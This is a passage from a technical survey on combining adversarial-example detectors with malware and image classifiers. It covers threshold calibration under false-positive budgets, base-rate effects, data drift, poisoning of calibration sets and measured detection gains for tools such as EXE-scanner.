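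Sensor theory also covers detectors placed in series. Viswanathan and Varshney prove that, for two detectors, the best serial arrangement performs at least as well as the best parallel one, because the second detector can use one threshold for inputs that the first detector flagged and another for inputs that it passed.

An add-on under the OR rule uses only the second of these, since every base alarm stands. With a second threshold, it could cancel base alarms on files that it scored very low and use the recovered false-positive budget elsewhere. It could do this even if the base product returned only a verdict. This would be risky with EXE-scanner, because its training set contained no unaltered malware, so a low score is weak evidence that a file is harmless.

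The OR rule becomes a poorer choice as the number of detectors grows. Viswanathan and Varshney report that, for many similar detectors with the same threshold, the best rule is to raise an alarm when at least a fixed number of them fire. Crawford and colleagues proposed randomised chains of up to ten engines, in which one engine's alarm is enough. Requiring two or three alarms might make better use of the same false-positive budget.

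Medical researchers arrived at the same rules for combining two diagnostic tests, and call the OR rule "believe the positive" and the AND rule "believe the negative". Fanshawe and colleagues also describe "believe the extreme", in which only people with an unclear first result take the second test. A malware detector could do something similar by running the add-on only on files that score just below the base threshold. That would save computing time and could catch attacks that stop changing a file as soon as it passes, but an attacker could avoid the add-on by lowering the base score further.

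According to *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, requiring every test to be positive (the AND rule) is more attractive when a disease is rare, because it reduces false alarms. Adversarial files are probably rare too, but the AND rule cannot catch the ones that fool the base classifier, so the operator has to control false alarms with a strict threshold on the add-on detector instead.

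### When adversarial files are rare

If 100 of a million files are adversarial, an add-on that detects 90% of them, with an added false-positive rate of 0.1%, raises about 90 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Only about 8% of its alarms are correct. Detecting all 100 would increase that figure to just 9%, while cutting the added false-positive rate to 0.01% would increase it to 47%.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about systems that detect break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusive record and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the others, about 66% of its alarms are true. If it catches only 70% of the intrusive records, the figure falls to 58%. But if it wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, only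 about 2% of its alarms are true, even if it catches every intrusive record.

Axelsson expected people to start ignoring such a system. He had no experiments on intrusion detection, but studies of power station and factory operators suggested to him that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. An add-on that blocks files automatically doesn't need people to keep responding to its alarms, but it blocks about 11 harmless programs for every adversarial file it stops.

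The base classifier's correct alarms can hide how many of the add-on's alarms are false. Suppose the million files also include 12,000 ordinary malicious ones, and the base classifier catches 90% of those with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. About 92% of its alarms are correct. After the operator installs the add-on, about 85% of the whole system's alarms are still correct, although more than nine in ten of the new ones are false. The operator should therefore count the add-on's alarms separately. Adversarial files make up only 0.8% of the malware in this stream, and in the worked example it isn't worth allowing the add-on any false alarms until that share reaches 3.3%.

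## How many benign samples the thresholds need, and when they stop being valid

A threshold that flags 0.1% of the calibration set will flag a somewhat different share of the files that arrive later. Part of the difference comes from chance in which files the operator collected, and a larger calibration set reduces that part. The rest comes from changes over time in the kinds of files that arrive, which collecting more old files can't correct.

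### The rank rule

Suppose an operator has *n* benign scores that played no part in training and wants a false-positive rate of at most α. The rank rule, which Yun and colleagues use for their detector, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The detector flags a new input only if its score is higher than the threshold. If *k* is larger than *n*, the set is too small and the threshold is infinite.

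The rule requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one unchanging population meet this condition. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 positions in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the *n* + 1 − *k* positions above *k*, so the probability of a false alarm is

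(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1).

Because *k* is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), this probability is at most α.

For a system under the OR rule, the operator fixes the base threshold and ranks the combined scores from the earlier calibration procedure. The rank rule usually allows one fewer false alarm than that procedure. In the example with 1,000 files and a budget of 0.5%, it allows four instead of five, so the add-on flags file 4 but not file 5. Allowing five would make the average false-alarm rate on future files 6/1,001, or 0.60%, which is over the budget.

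The choice between the plain quantile and the rank rule matters more with small calibration sets. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* sets the threshold of its detector, SAEgis, from 100 clean images at a target false-positive rate of 2%. It uses the plain 98% quantile, which leaves two of the 100 scores above the threshold. The paper says this "ensures" a rate of at most 2%, which is true of the calibration images, but the average rate on new images from the same source is 3/101, or about 3%. The rank rule would leave one score above the threshold, for an average rate of 2/101, or 1.98%.

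### A guarantee for one calibration set

The rank rule controls the average rate over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, but an operator has only one. With 100 images and a 2% target, about 40% of calibration sets would give a threshold whose actual rate is above 2%, even under the rank rule. Yun and colleagues measured this spread at a 5% target by drawing 100 random calibration sets of each size and testing every threshold on the same 5,000 other images.

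| Calibration images | Average false-positive rate | Standard deviation, in points | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 | 8.32% |
| 250 | 5.04% | 1.17 | 7.04% |
| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 | 7.12% |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 | 6.20% |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 | 5.76% |

The spread in the last row is probably too small. All the sets came from one pool of 5,000 images, so sets of 2,500 overlap heavily. Independent sets of that size would have a standard deviation of about 0.44 points.

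With the threshold set on all 5,000 calibration images, the detector flagged 279 of the 5,000 test images, or 5.58%. Random variation in the calibration set and in the test set each adds a standard deviation of about 0.31 points, or about 0.44 combined, so chance could easily explain the 0.58-point excess over 5%.

Tong, Feng and Li (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics*, gave a stricter rule that covers the calibration set the operator actually has. The operator chooses an acceptable risk δ, such as 5%, that the threshold's true rate exceeds α. The threshold may then leave at most *m* benign scores above it, where *m* is the largest number for which

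P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ m) ≤ δ.

The left side is the probability of seeing *m* or fewer false alarms among *n* independent benign files if the true false-alarm rate were α. When that probability is small, seeing only *m* false alarms is good evidence that the true rate is below α.

An operator needs the fewest benign samples when *m* is zero, which makes the threshold the highest benign score. The condition then becomes (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. At 95% confidence, the operator needs at least 299 samples for a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

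Kozak and colleagues calibrated EXE-scanner on 24,202 benign files. The table shows how many false alarms each rule would allow on that many files.

| Budget | Share of the files, rounded down | Rank rule | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 242 | 241 | 216 |
| 0.1% | 24 | 23 | 15 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 1 | set too small |

Even a system that flagged none of the 24,202 files would give only about 91% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 0.01%. With more files, the stricter rule also allows a larger share of the nominal number of false alarms. With a million benign files and a 0.1% limit, it allows about 947 instead of 1,000.

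### Leaving room for the add-on

The base classifier in those experiments raised 242, 24 and 2 false alarms at the three settings. Each number exceeds what either rule allows, so the operator could certify neither the base classifier nor the system. EXE-scanner added no false alarms on the calibration files, but a threshold just above the highest score in a sample could still flag the next benign file.

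The operator therefore has to leave some slack when setting the base threshold. Suppose the budget is 1% and the base classifier's true rate is 0.8%. The base classifier would flag about 194 of 24,202 benign files, and the 95% rule would let the add-on flag about 22 more. With a budget of 0.1% and a base rate of 0.05%, the base classifier would flag about 12 and the add-on could flag three more. Raising the base threshold to create this slack can cause malware flips, so a larger calibration set may be the better way to make room.

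### Choosing both thresholds from the same data

Both rules assume that the operator fixes everything except the last threshold before looking at the calibration scores. Searching over pairs of thresholds violates this assumption. Suppose the operator tries 100 pairs on the calibration set and keeps the one with the best detection rate among those within the false-positive budget. Some pairs whose true false-positive rate is over the budget will be within it on the calibration set by chance. The search tends to pick these pairs because thresholds that flag more benign inputs usually detect more attacks too.

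The simplest remedy is to split the benign files. The operator searches on one part, keeps only the base threshold, and sets the add-on's threshold on the other part with either rule. This leaves fewer files for calibration. With a budget of 0.1%, the 95% rule allows six false alarms (0.050%) on half of the 24,202 files, compared with 15 (0.062%) on the full set.

An operator who wants to use every file for calibration can correct for the number of pairs instead. Dividing a total risk of 5% among 100 pairs allows each pair a risk of 0.05%. The minimum number of benign files then rises from 2,995 to 7,598 for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and from 29,956 to 76,006 for 0.01%. On the 24,202 files, a pair would pass at 0.1% only if it raised nine or fewer false alarms.

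*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a general version of this approach that can avoid most of the penalty. For each pair, the operator tests the hypothesis that the system's true false-positive rate is above the budget. The p-value is the probability that a system exactly at the budget would raise as few false alarms as this pair did. The operator can order the pairs before seeing the calibration data, for instance from strictest to loosest, then test each in turn at the full 5% and stop at the first one that fails. The probability that any pair that passed exceeds the budget is at most 5%. With this method, each pair may raise up to 15 false alarms on the 24,202 files instead of nine.

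The operator can choose any pair that passed, for example the one with the highest detection rate. The order of testing matters because a pair that fails early prevents the operator from reaching better ones later in the list. A separate set of benign and malicious files can help find a good order. The certificate covers only false positives, so the detection rate of the chosen pair still has to be measured on separate test data.

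### Ties, near-copies and reused files

Models built from decision trees can give many files exactly the same score. Suppose four false alarms are allowed among 1,000 benign files, the two highest scores are 0.99 and 0.98, and the next eight files all score 0.97. The rank rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score, 0.97. Flagging only files that score above 0.97 produces two false alarms, which is within the limit but leaves two of the allowed false alarms unused. Also flagging the files that score exactly 0.97 produces ten, which exceeds the limit.

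The 95% rule counts independent samples, but ten versions of one installer will usually get similar scores. A set of 30,000 files made up of ten versions each of 3,000 programs therefore gives little more information than 3,000 independent samples, which is enough for a rate of 0.1% but far too few for 0.01%. The operator can group files by program or publisher and draw one from each group. Removing files with identical fingerprints doesn't help, since even the smallest change to a file gives it a new fingerprint. The operator must also avoid splitting near-copies between the training and calibration sets. The add-on has learned to give the training copies low scores, so near-copies in the calibration set will also score low and pull the threshold down.

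Files used to set a threshold can't also be used to test it, so the "1%" that Kozak and colleagues report for files from before 2022 is a target they chose, not a rate they measured.

### When benign inputs change

More samples make the threshold more precise for the population they came from, but they don't help if new inputs come from a different one. Yun and colleagues set a 5% threshold on clean test images, then applied it to harmless images they altered in five ways. They also set a new threshold for each type of alteration, using other images altered the same way.

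| Change to the images | False-positive rate, old threshold | False-positive rate, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Random noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

The old threshold was still usable when brightness or contrast changed, but it flagged most of the pixelated images. Recalibration brought all five rates back to between 4.50% and 5.36% without retraining.

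The same change can make a strict threshold exceed its target by a larger factor. In another test with strong random noise, a threshold set to flag 5% of benign images flagged 17.51%, 3.5 times its target, while one set to flag 1% flagged 12.38%, more than 12 times its target. Yun and colleagues included only images that the base classifier still assigned to the same class after the noise was added.

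Restoring the false-positive rate may reduce the detection rate. In a related experiment, Yun and colleagues set thresholds using one type of harmless image change at a time, then using three types together. The threshold from cropped images detected 96.12% of attacks but flagged 26.61% of flipped images and 22.31% of noisy ones. The threshold from the pooled images kept all three false-positive rates between 4.26% and 5.61%, but detected only 88.41% of attacks. The score in this experiment compares each image with its clean original, which a deployed detector doesn't have, so the exact figures would not apply in deployment.

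A threshold can also become too strict, so that the detector misses attacks. When SAEgis moved from everyday photographs to medical images, the type of error depended on which attack had supplied its features. With features from an older attack, clean medical images activated more of them than expected, which caused the many false alarms described earlier. With features from a newer attack, the activation counts fell, and SAEgis caught only 66 of 100 attacked medical images. An operator who watched only for false alarms would not have noticed this problem, because SAEgis flagged only about one of 100 clean images.

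### EXE-scanner on newer files

Windows programs change over time without anyone altering them on purpose. Kozak and colleagues kept their old thresholds for the newer test set, which contains files from 2022 to 2024. They compared EXE-scanner with a fine-tuned version of the base classifier and with a version retrained from scratch.

| Old threshold | Measure | Base classifier | With EXE-scanner | Fine-tuned | Retrained |
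|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1%" | False-positive rate | 3.51% | 3.51% | 3.61% | 3.69% |
| | Adversarial files detected | 69.58% | 69.70% | 77.90% | 51.75% |
| "0.1%" | False-positive rate | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| | Adversarial files detected | 47.39% | 48.14% | 46.07% | 7.78% |
| "0.01%" | False-positive rate | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| | Adversarial files detected | 26.19% | 28.63% | 19.79% | 1.51% |

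The base classifier's false-positive rate rose at one threshold and fell at the other, so no single correction factor could fix both. At the "1%" threshold, it flagged about 1,070 of the 30,514 newer benign files, when it should have flagged about 305. At the "0.1%" threshold, it flagged about nine. With unchanged data it would have flagged about 31, give or take eight, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Compared with the older benign files, more of the newer ones looked moderately suspicious and fewer looked extremely suspicious.

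EXE-scanner added very little on these files. Of 8,076 adversarial files, it caught about 10 that the base classifier missed at the "1%" threshold, 60 at "0.1%" and 200 at "0.01%". The gain at "0.01%" was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 39 on files from before 2022. Fine-tuning did better at the "1%" threshold and worse at the other two. Retraining did much worse than the unmodified base classifier at all three.

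To recalibrate at the "1%" threshold, the operator would have to raise the base classifier's threshold before the add-on could flag anything, because the base classifier alone is far over a 1% false-alarm budget. At "0.1%", the base classifier raises about nine of the 21 false alarms that the 95% rule allows on 30,514 files, which leaves about 12 for EXE-scanner. Kozak and colleagues did not test recalibration. A new threshold can't help with adversarial files that score no higher than newer benign ones, so the operator has to retrain the add-on to catch those.

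Some studies of malware over time cannot detect such changes because their benign files have no dates. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested a Windows detector that its operator updates every month with new samples. Each month, between 27% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before. The 16,000 benign files had no collection dates, so Li and colleagues assumed that benign software stays the same over time and set all thresholds on benign files assigned to the older period. The rise from 1% to 3.51% in EXE-scanner's base classifier shows that this assumption is risky.

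In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) followed 30 malware detectors over a longer period. They trained the detectors on files from 2017 or earlier, set a 1% false-positive threshold on those with an adjustable score, and kept it for files dated 2019 to 2022. The F1 score of a decision-tree model using EMBER features fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.78, and MalConv's fell from 0.99 to 0.52. F1 combines missed malware and false alarms, so these figures don't show how much of the drop a new threshold could reverse. Even among the six detectors that held up best, scores rose and fell between four-month periods instead of declining steadily. Some of that movement may come from wrong dates, since the dates were taken from the files themselves and malware authors can forge them. Still, if performance changes this irregularly, recalibrating on a fixed date could easily be too late.

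### Calibration methods for changing data

Statisticians have extended the rank rule to data that are not exchangeable. Each extension replaces exchangeability with some other information about the change.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration sample by how common that kind of input is in the new population relative to the calibration set. Suppose developer tools make up 10% of the calibration files but 30% of the benign files at a new customer. Each developer tool gets a weight of 3 and every other file a weight of 0.78, and the operator sets the threshold using the weighted share of scores above it. The method needs accurate weights, which are hard to estimate when the populations differ in thousands of features. Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, in this example to about 69% of the actual size.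 Weighting can't account for kinds of programs that never appear in the calibration set.

When inputs change gradually, the operator can give recent samples more weight without estimating how the population has changed. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how far the error rate can then exceed its target. The limit depends on how different the weighted samples are from the new input, which the operator usually doesn't know. If the target is 0.1%, even a small difference could make the limit larger than the target itself.

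Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold from feedback. Applied to false alarms, their method replaces α in the rank rule with a working level *a*, and updates it after each benign input:

new a = old a + γ(α − e),

where *e* is 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. The average false-positive rate approaches α over time, however the inputs change.

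The guarantee is of limited use with very small budgets. With α at 0.1% and γ at 0.005, one false alarm lowers *a* from 0.001 to about −0.004, and each benign input that passes raises it by only 0.000005. The threshold is infinite while *a* is negative, so the add-on raises no alarms until about 800 benign inputs have passed. An attacker who can trigger a false alarm could exploit that gap. A smaller γ avoids the gap but adapts more slowly. The method also requires labels for benign inputs, but an operator normally investigates only the inputs that raise an alarm.

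For a small budget, collecting new benign files and repeating the ordinary calibration is probably more reliable than any of these methods.

### Recalibrating a deployed system

The operator should recalibrate not only after changing the base classifier or base threshold, but also after changing the preprocessing or moving to a new population, such as another customer or a new version of Windows. Yun and colleagues note that larger changes may also require refitting parts of the detector. The operator then needs to set the final threshold on benign samples that were not used in the refitting.

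Operators need to monitor for gradual changes. In the earlier stream of 80,000 benign files, a budget of 0.1% allows 80 false alarms. If the base classifier accounts for 40 of them and the add-on suddenly raises 200 alarms, either the benign files have changed or an attack is under way, and checking a random sample of the alarms will show which. A threshold that has become too strict causes no such jump in alarms. The operator can detect this by regularly scoring a new batch of known benign files and comparing the false alarm rate with the expected one.

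The new calibration files should come from the population that the system serves. Kozak and colleagues collected benign programs from a fresh Windows 10 installation, GitHub and the package manager Chocolatey, in addition to samples from the EMBER dataset. A company that runs its own accounting software would need to add that software to the set. Using only files that the current system has passed would remove every false alarm from the set and make the new threshold too low. Discarding files that several antivirus engines flag has a similar effect, since those are often the benign files most likely to cause false alarms. Labels matter most for the highest-scoring files. In a set of 30,000 files, an analyst can check the top 100 by hand, and mislabelled files far below the threshold will barely affect it.

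An attacker can exploit the same property. With 30,514 files and a 0.1% budget, the 95% rule allows 21 scores above the threshold. If the base classifier's alarms account for nine of those 21, an attacker who gets 13 high-scoring files (0.04% of the set) accepted as benign can push the threshold up to the lowest of their scores. Flooding the set with harmless, low-scoring files lowers the threshold and causes false alarms on everyone else's programs.

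Files that anyone can submit are therefore a poor basis for calibration. The operator can draw most of the set from software obtained directly from known publishers, limit how many files come from any one source, and hold new files for a few weeks so that antivirus vendors have time to recognise malware among them. The operator can also keep a core set that never changes and use it to check each new threshold. If the new files give a very different threshold from the core set, someone should examine the files responsible before the new threshold goes live.

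Even a legitimate new threshold can introduce errors. If it is higher than the old one, the detector may miss malware it used to catch, and if it is lower, the detector may flag goodware it used to accept. Before release, the operator can apply both thresholds to recent files and inspect every file whose verdict changes.

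## Detection gains against attacks that ignore the detector

An unaware attack is the easiest test for an add-on, because the attacker isn't trying to evade it. Kozak and colleagues gave the base classifier files altered to fool other malware classifiers, then attached EXE-scanner and measured how many more the system caught. EXE-scanner did well on files from before 2022, the same period as its training data.

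| False-positive budget | Adversarial malware, base classifier alone | Adversarial malware, with EXE-scanner | Ordinary malware, base classifier alone | Ordinary malware, with EXE-scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.18% | 97.27% | 90.88% | 92.69% |
| 0.1% | 52.35% | 78.04% | 52.44% | 59.95% |
| 0.01% | 31.94% | 71.10% | 37.46% | 47.05% |

The gain on adversarial files grows from 6 points at a 1% budget to 26 at 0.1% and 39 at 0.01%, mainly because the base classifier misses 9% of them at the loosest setting and 68% at the strictest. EXE-scanner catches between 54% and 69% of the missed adversarial files at every setting, but only 15% to 20% of the ordinary malware that the base classifier misses.

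The add-on's threshold also rises less than the base classifier's. It has to stay above the scores of all the benign files that the base classifier passes. When the budget shrinks from 0.1% to 0.01%, the base classifier passes only 22 more benign files. If none of them has an unusually high EXE-scanner score, the add-on's threshold stays the same. The base classifier loses 20.4 points of adversarial detection, while the system loses only 6.9.

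All these rates are probably somewhat optimistic, especially at 0.01%, because the thresholds were set on the test files.

### Results by attack

Kozak and colleagues also tested altered files on the classifiers the files were made to fool, which were MalConv and decision-tree models that use extracted features. They kept EXE-scanner's "1%" threshold from the original pairing.

| Attack | Classifier attacked | Caught by that classifier alone | Caught with EXE-scanner | Share of missed files that EXE-scanner caught |
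|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAB-Malware | MalConv | 9.33% | 89.93% | 89% |
| MAB-Malware | decision trees | 26.27% | 76.47% | 68% |
| FullDOS | MalConv | 45.00% | 83.00% | 69% |
| AMG-PPO | decision trees | 45.40% | 93.97% | 89% |
| ExtendDOS | MalConv | 57.17% | 90.82% | 79% |
| FGSM | MalConv | 58.61% | 87.48% | 70% |
| AMG-Random | decision trees | 62.37% | 93.43% | 83% |
| GAMMA | MalConv | 63.96% | 95.69% | 88% |
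| PartialDOS | MalConv | 67.40% | 87.40% | 61% |
| Gym-Malware, first version | decision trees | 93.27% | 94.97% | 25% |
| Gym-Malware, second version | decision trees | 93.54% | 94.69% | 18% |

EXE-scanner improved detection most where the attacked classifier did worst. MalConv caught fewer than one in ten of the MAB-Malware files made to fool it, and EXE-scanner caught most of the rest. Few Gym-Malware files got past the classifier they targeted, so EXE-scanner had little to add, and it also caught a much smaller share of those files.

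MAB-Malware aimed at decision trees was the hardest attack for the combined system to detect, and almost a quarter of its files got past both models. One likely reason is that the attacked classifier and EXE-scanner both use the EMBER features. Shared features can't be the whole explanation, because EXE-scanner caught 89% of the AMG-PPO files that a similar classifier had missed.

Files made to fool one classifier often fail against another. The MAB-Malware files aimed at MalConv got past it 91% of the time but got past the original base classifier only 7% of the time. Those aimed at decision trees got past their target 74% of the time and the base classifier, also a set of decision trees, 29% of the time. This is why the base classifier could catch 91% of adversarial files on its own at a 1% budget.

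The false-positive rates of these pairings are not reported. EXE-scanner probably added very few false positives, since only about four of the 24,202 benign files seem to score above its "1%" threshold.

A bigger limitation is that the same eleven attack set-ups produced both the training and the test files. The original malware differed between the two sets, so the results show that EXE-scanner can recognise a known attack on new malware, but not how well it would detect a new kind of attack. The training malware also came from a single public collection and consisted mostly of trojans.

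### Comparison with retraining

An operator who owns the base classifier could instead retrain it on the same adversarial files. Kozak and colleagues tried fine-tuning the classifier and training one from scratch, and set a separate threshold for each model to meet the budget.

| Budget | Update | Adversarial malware caught | Ordinary malware caught | Malware flips | Goodware flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
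| 1% | EXE-scanner | 97.27% | 92.69% | 0 | 0 |
| | Fine-tuning | 97.78% | 94.40% | 31 | 56 |
| | Full retraining | 98.24% | 95.70% | 169 | 154 |
| 0.1% | EXE-scanner | 78.04% | 59.95% | 0 | 0 |
| | Fine-tuning | 64.71% | 68.03% | 64 | 8 |
| | Full retraining | 86.98% | 82.44% | 630 | 16 |
| 0.01% | EXE-scanner | 71.10% | 47.05% | 0 | 0 |
| | Fine-tuning | 37.96% | 40.26% | 242 | 1 |
| | Full retraining | 32.32% | 24.97% | 2,305 | 2 |

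At a 1% budget, the three updates detect nearly the same share of adversarial files and fine-tuning is by far the fastest, so an operator who can tolerate a few dozen flips has little reason to choose the add-on.

Full retraining is the best detector at 0.1%, catching about 1,720 more of the 16,323 malicious files than the system with EXE-scanner. It misses 630 malicious files that the old classifier caught (malware flips), but newly catches almost ten times as many. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to miss a file that customers were already protected from.

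At the 0.01% setting, full retraining does worse than making no change. It catches about 2,100 malicious files that the original classifier missed, but misses 2,305 that the original caught. EXE-scanner does far better, but very few benign files determine the thresholds at this setting. A few unusual programs among them could explain much of the fall in the retrained classifier's adversarial detection, from 87% at the 0.1% setting to 32% at 0.01%. Full retraining also did worst at 0.01% on newer files, but that test used the same threshold, so it is not independent confirmation.

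Kozak and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten benign files for every malicious one and got similar detection rates, as one would expect, because they removed malware at random and kept all the benign files. With proportionally less malware, precision fell from 98.49% to 90.63% for the system with EXE-scanner at the 1% setting. At the ratio of 80 to 1 cited earlier for network traffic, precision would be about 55%.

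### Is the comparison fair?

Separate thresholds are fair in one respect, because they hold every option to the same false-positive budget. Using the old classifier's threshold for every model would have mixed changes in the models with changes in how many alarms they raise.

The count of goodware flips is less fair, because it leaves out the false alarms that an update removes. At the 1% setting, the retrained classifier's detection rate and precision imply about 239 false alarms in total. Since 154 of those are new, it must have removed about 157 of the old classifier's 242. Fine-tuning also removed about as many false alarms as it added. EXE-scanner removed none of the 242, so a customer's harmless program that was already blocked stays blocked.

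The comparison also used ordinary adversarial training, with nothing in it to discourage flips. Angioni and colleagues developed a method that does discourage them, called robustness-congruent adversarial training. It starts from a new classifier that is already better than the old one and fine-tunes it on attacked images. For each image, the loss is

γ × classification error + α × distance from the new classifier's original outputs + β × distance from the old classifier's outputs.

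The three weights add up to 1. The last term applies only when the old classifier gets the attacked image right, so training preserves the old classifier's successes without copying its mistakes.

They tested the method on ten updates between CIFAR-10 classifiers and four between ImageNet classifiers. The table shows their average results for each update. An accuracy flip is an unaltered image that only the new classifier gets wrong. A robustness flip is an image on which the attack failed against the old classifier but succeeds against the new one.

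| Method | Accuracy flips, CIFAR-10 | Robustness flips, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy flips, ImageNet | Robustness flips, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simply replacing the classifier | 2.9% | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Positive-congruent training | 1.3% | 16.0% | 2.4% | 20.8% |
| Robustness-congruent training | 1.9% | 4.7% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

Positive-congruent training, the method from Yan and colleagues described earlier, penalises flips only on unaltered images, and it badly damages robustness. Robustness-congruent training avoids that damage and cuts accuracy flips by about a third on CIFAR-10. It changes robustness flips there by only 0.2 points, less than the standard error of about 0.5 for a single update. Over four successive ImageNet updates, each update still caused flips of both kinds on 1.6% to 2.4% of images.

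A penalty on flips would probably narrow the gap with EXE-scanner without closing it. Angioni and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and nobody seems to have tried their method on Windows malware with a strict limit on false positives. If their method halved malware flips, as positive-congruent training roughly did on Android, full retraining would still cause more than 1,100 flips at the 0.01% setting.

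### Gains with antivirus engines

Retraining isn't an option for the ten commercial antivirus engines, so this comparison is between each engine with and without the add-on. Adding EXE-scanner at its "0.01%" threshold raised the engines' detection rates for adversarial files from 76–97% to 89–98%. The looser "1%" threshold raised them to 95–98% but caused the four extra false alarms per engine described earlier.

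EXE-scanner helped the weakest engine most, raising its detection of adversarial files from 76.12% to 89.23%. The strongest engine went from 97.21% to 98.12%. The weakest engine caught 99.27% of ordinary malware, so it missed adversarial files because of their alterations. EXE-scanner raised detection of ordinary malware by at most 0.15 percentage points, because the engines already caught between 95% and almost 100% of it.

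The strongest engine alone caught more adversarial files than any of the other nine did with EXE-scanner at the "0.01%" threshold, so a company that is free to change products might do better by switching than by adding EXE-scanner. A company tied to a weaker product can gain about 4 to 13 points by attaching EXE-scanner, if it faces attacks like the ones in this test.

### Gains with image classifiers

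The image detector from Yun and colleagues produced similarly large gains on CIFAR-10, but at much higher false-positive rates. The table shows robust accuracy for the classifier alone and for the whole system.

| Attack | Base classifier alone | System, 5% false positives | System, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 25.75% | 90.80% | 99.96% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 99.27% | 99.95% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 47.17% | 96.14% | 100.00% |
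| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 88.86% | 93.87% |

The system did worst against AutoAttack. Even when the detector flagged half of all clean images, about 6% of the AutoAttack images still got through.

At the 5% setting, clean accuracy fell from 92.49% to 88.70%. The loss was less than five points because some of the flagged images were already mislabelled. If the detector had flagged correctly and incorrectly labelled clean images at the same rate, accuracy would have fallen by 5% of 92.49, or 4.62 points. The actual loss of 3.79 points means that it flagged about 16% of the mislabelled clean images but only 4% of the correctly labelled ones. One likely reason is the entropy term in Logit-layer Testing, which raises the score when the classifier is unsure.

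Yun and colleagues also tested an attack called SimBA, which sends the classifier up to 1,000 queries and uses only its outputs. Among images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, robust accuracy was 5.54% without the detector and 97.62% with it at the 5% setting. SimBA never queried the detector, so this was also an unaware attack.

The operator still has to choose a false-positive rate. A separate FGSM test gives the options below.

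| False-positive rate | Attacked images flagged | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean × robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.67% | 91.77% | 71.43% | 65.55% |
| 5% | 86.79% | 88.53% | 91.54% | 81.04% |
| 10% | 95.42% | 84.60% | 97.26% | 82.28% |
| 20% | 99.00% | 76.07% | 99.42% | 75.63% |

If nobody knows how many inputs are attacks, Yun and colleagues choose the rate with the highest product of clean and robust accuracy, which is 10%. They prove that overall accuracy can't fall below this product. A tighter limit is the smaller of clean and robust accuracy, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two. By that limit, the worst case is 88.53% at the 5% rate and 84.60% at the 10% rate, so 5% is the safer choice.

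If at most 1% of inputs are attacks, their method sets the false-positive rate to 1%. But if exactly 1% are attacks, the classifier would be right on about 91.8% of inputs without a detector and 91.6% with one. The detector improves accuracy only when more than about 1.6% of inputs are attacks.

### Low budgets and the area under the curve

Lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% cut FGSM detection from 87% to 58%. Many studies of image detectors report the area under the ROC curve, which obscures such drops. This area is the average detection rate over all false-positive rates, so rates below 0.1% get only a thousandth of the weight.

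A detector that caught nothing until its false-positive rate reached 0.1%, and everything from there on, would have an area under the ROC curve of 0.999, but it would be useless to an operator with a false-positive budget below 0.1%. A second detector might catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms, with its detection rate then rising linearly to 100% as the false-positive rate rises to 100%. Its area would be only 0.95, but it would be far better for malware detection.

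Published areas under the ROC curve can also be hard to reconcile with results at a fixed threshold. For AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, Yun and colleagues report an area of 0.9999, but also detection rates of 88.86% at 5% false positives and 93.87% at 50%. A curve through those two points can't have an area above about 0.96. The two sets of results must therefore come from different runs, although the dataset, classifier design and attack strength appear to be the same. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so an operator should plan on the lower figures.

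The detector BEYOND shows a similar gap between studies. Yun and colleagues report an area of 0.99 for it against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Shen and colleagues tested it on the same dataset with a different classifier. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught only 74% of AutoAttack images and 84% to 90% of images from nine other attacks.

Shen and colleagues designed Falcon to detect attacks on closed classifiers. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught about 80% of attacked images on six commercial services, including ones from Google, Amazon and Baidu. The other detectors they tried caught at least 13 percentage points fewer.

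The lowest false-alarm rate reported in these image tests is 1%, ten times a malware budget of 0.1%. The detection rate of Yun and colleagues' detector falls steeply when the false-alarm rate is lowered from 5% to 1%, which suggests that it may perform poorly at 0.1%.

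## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector

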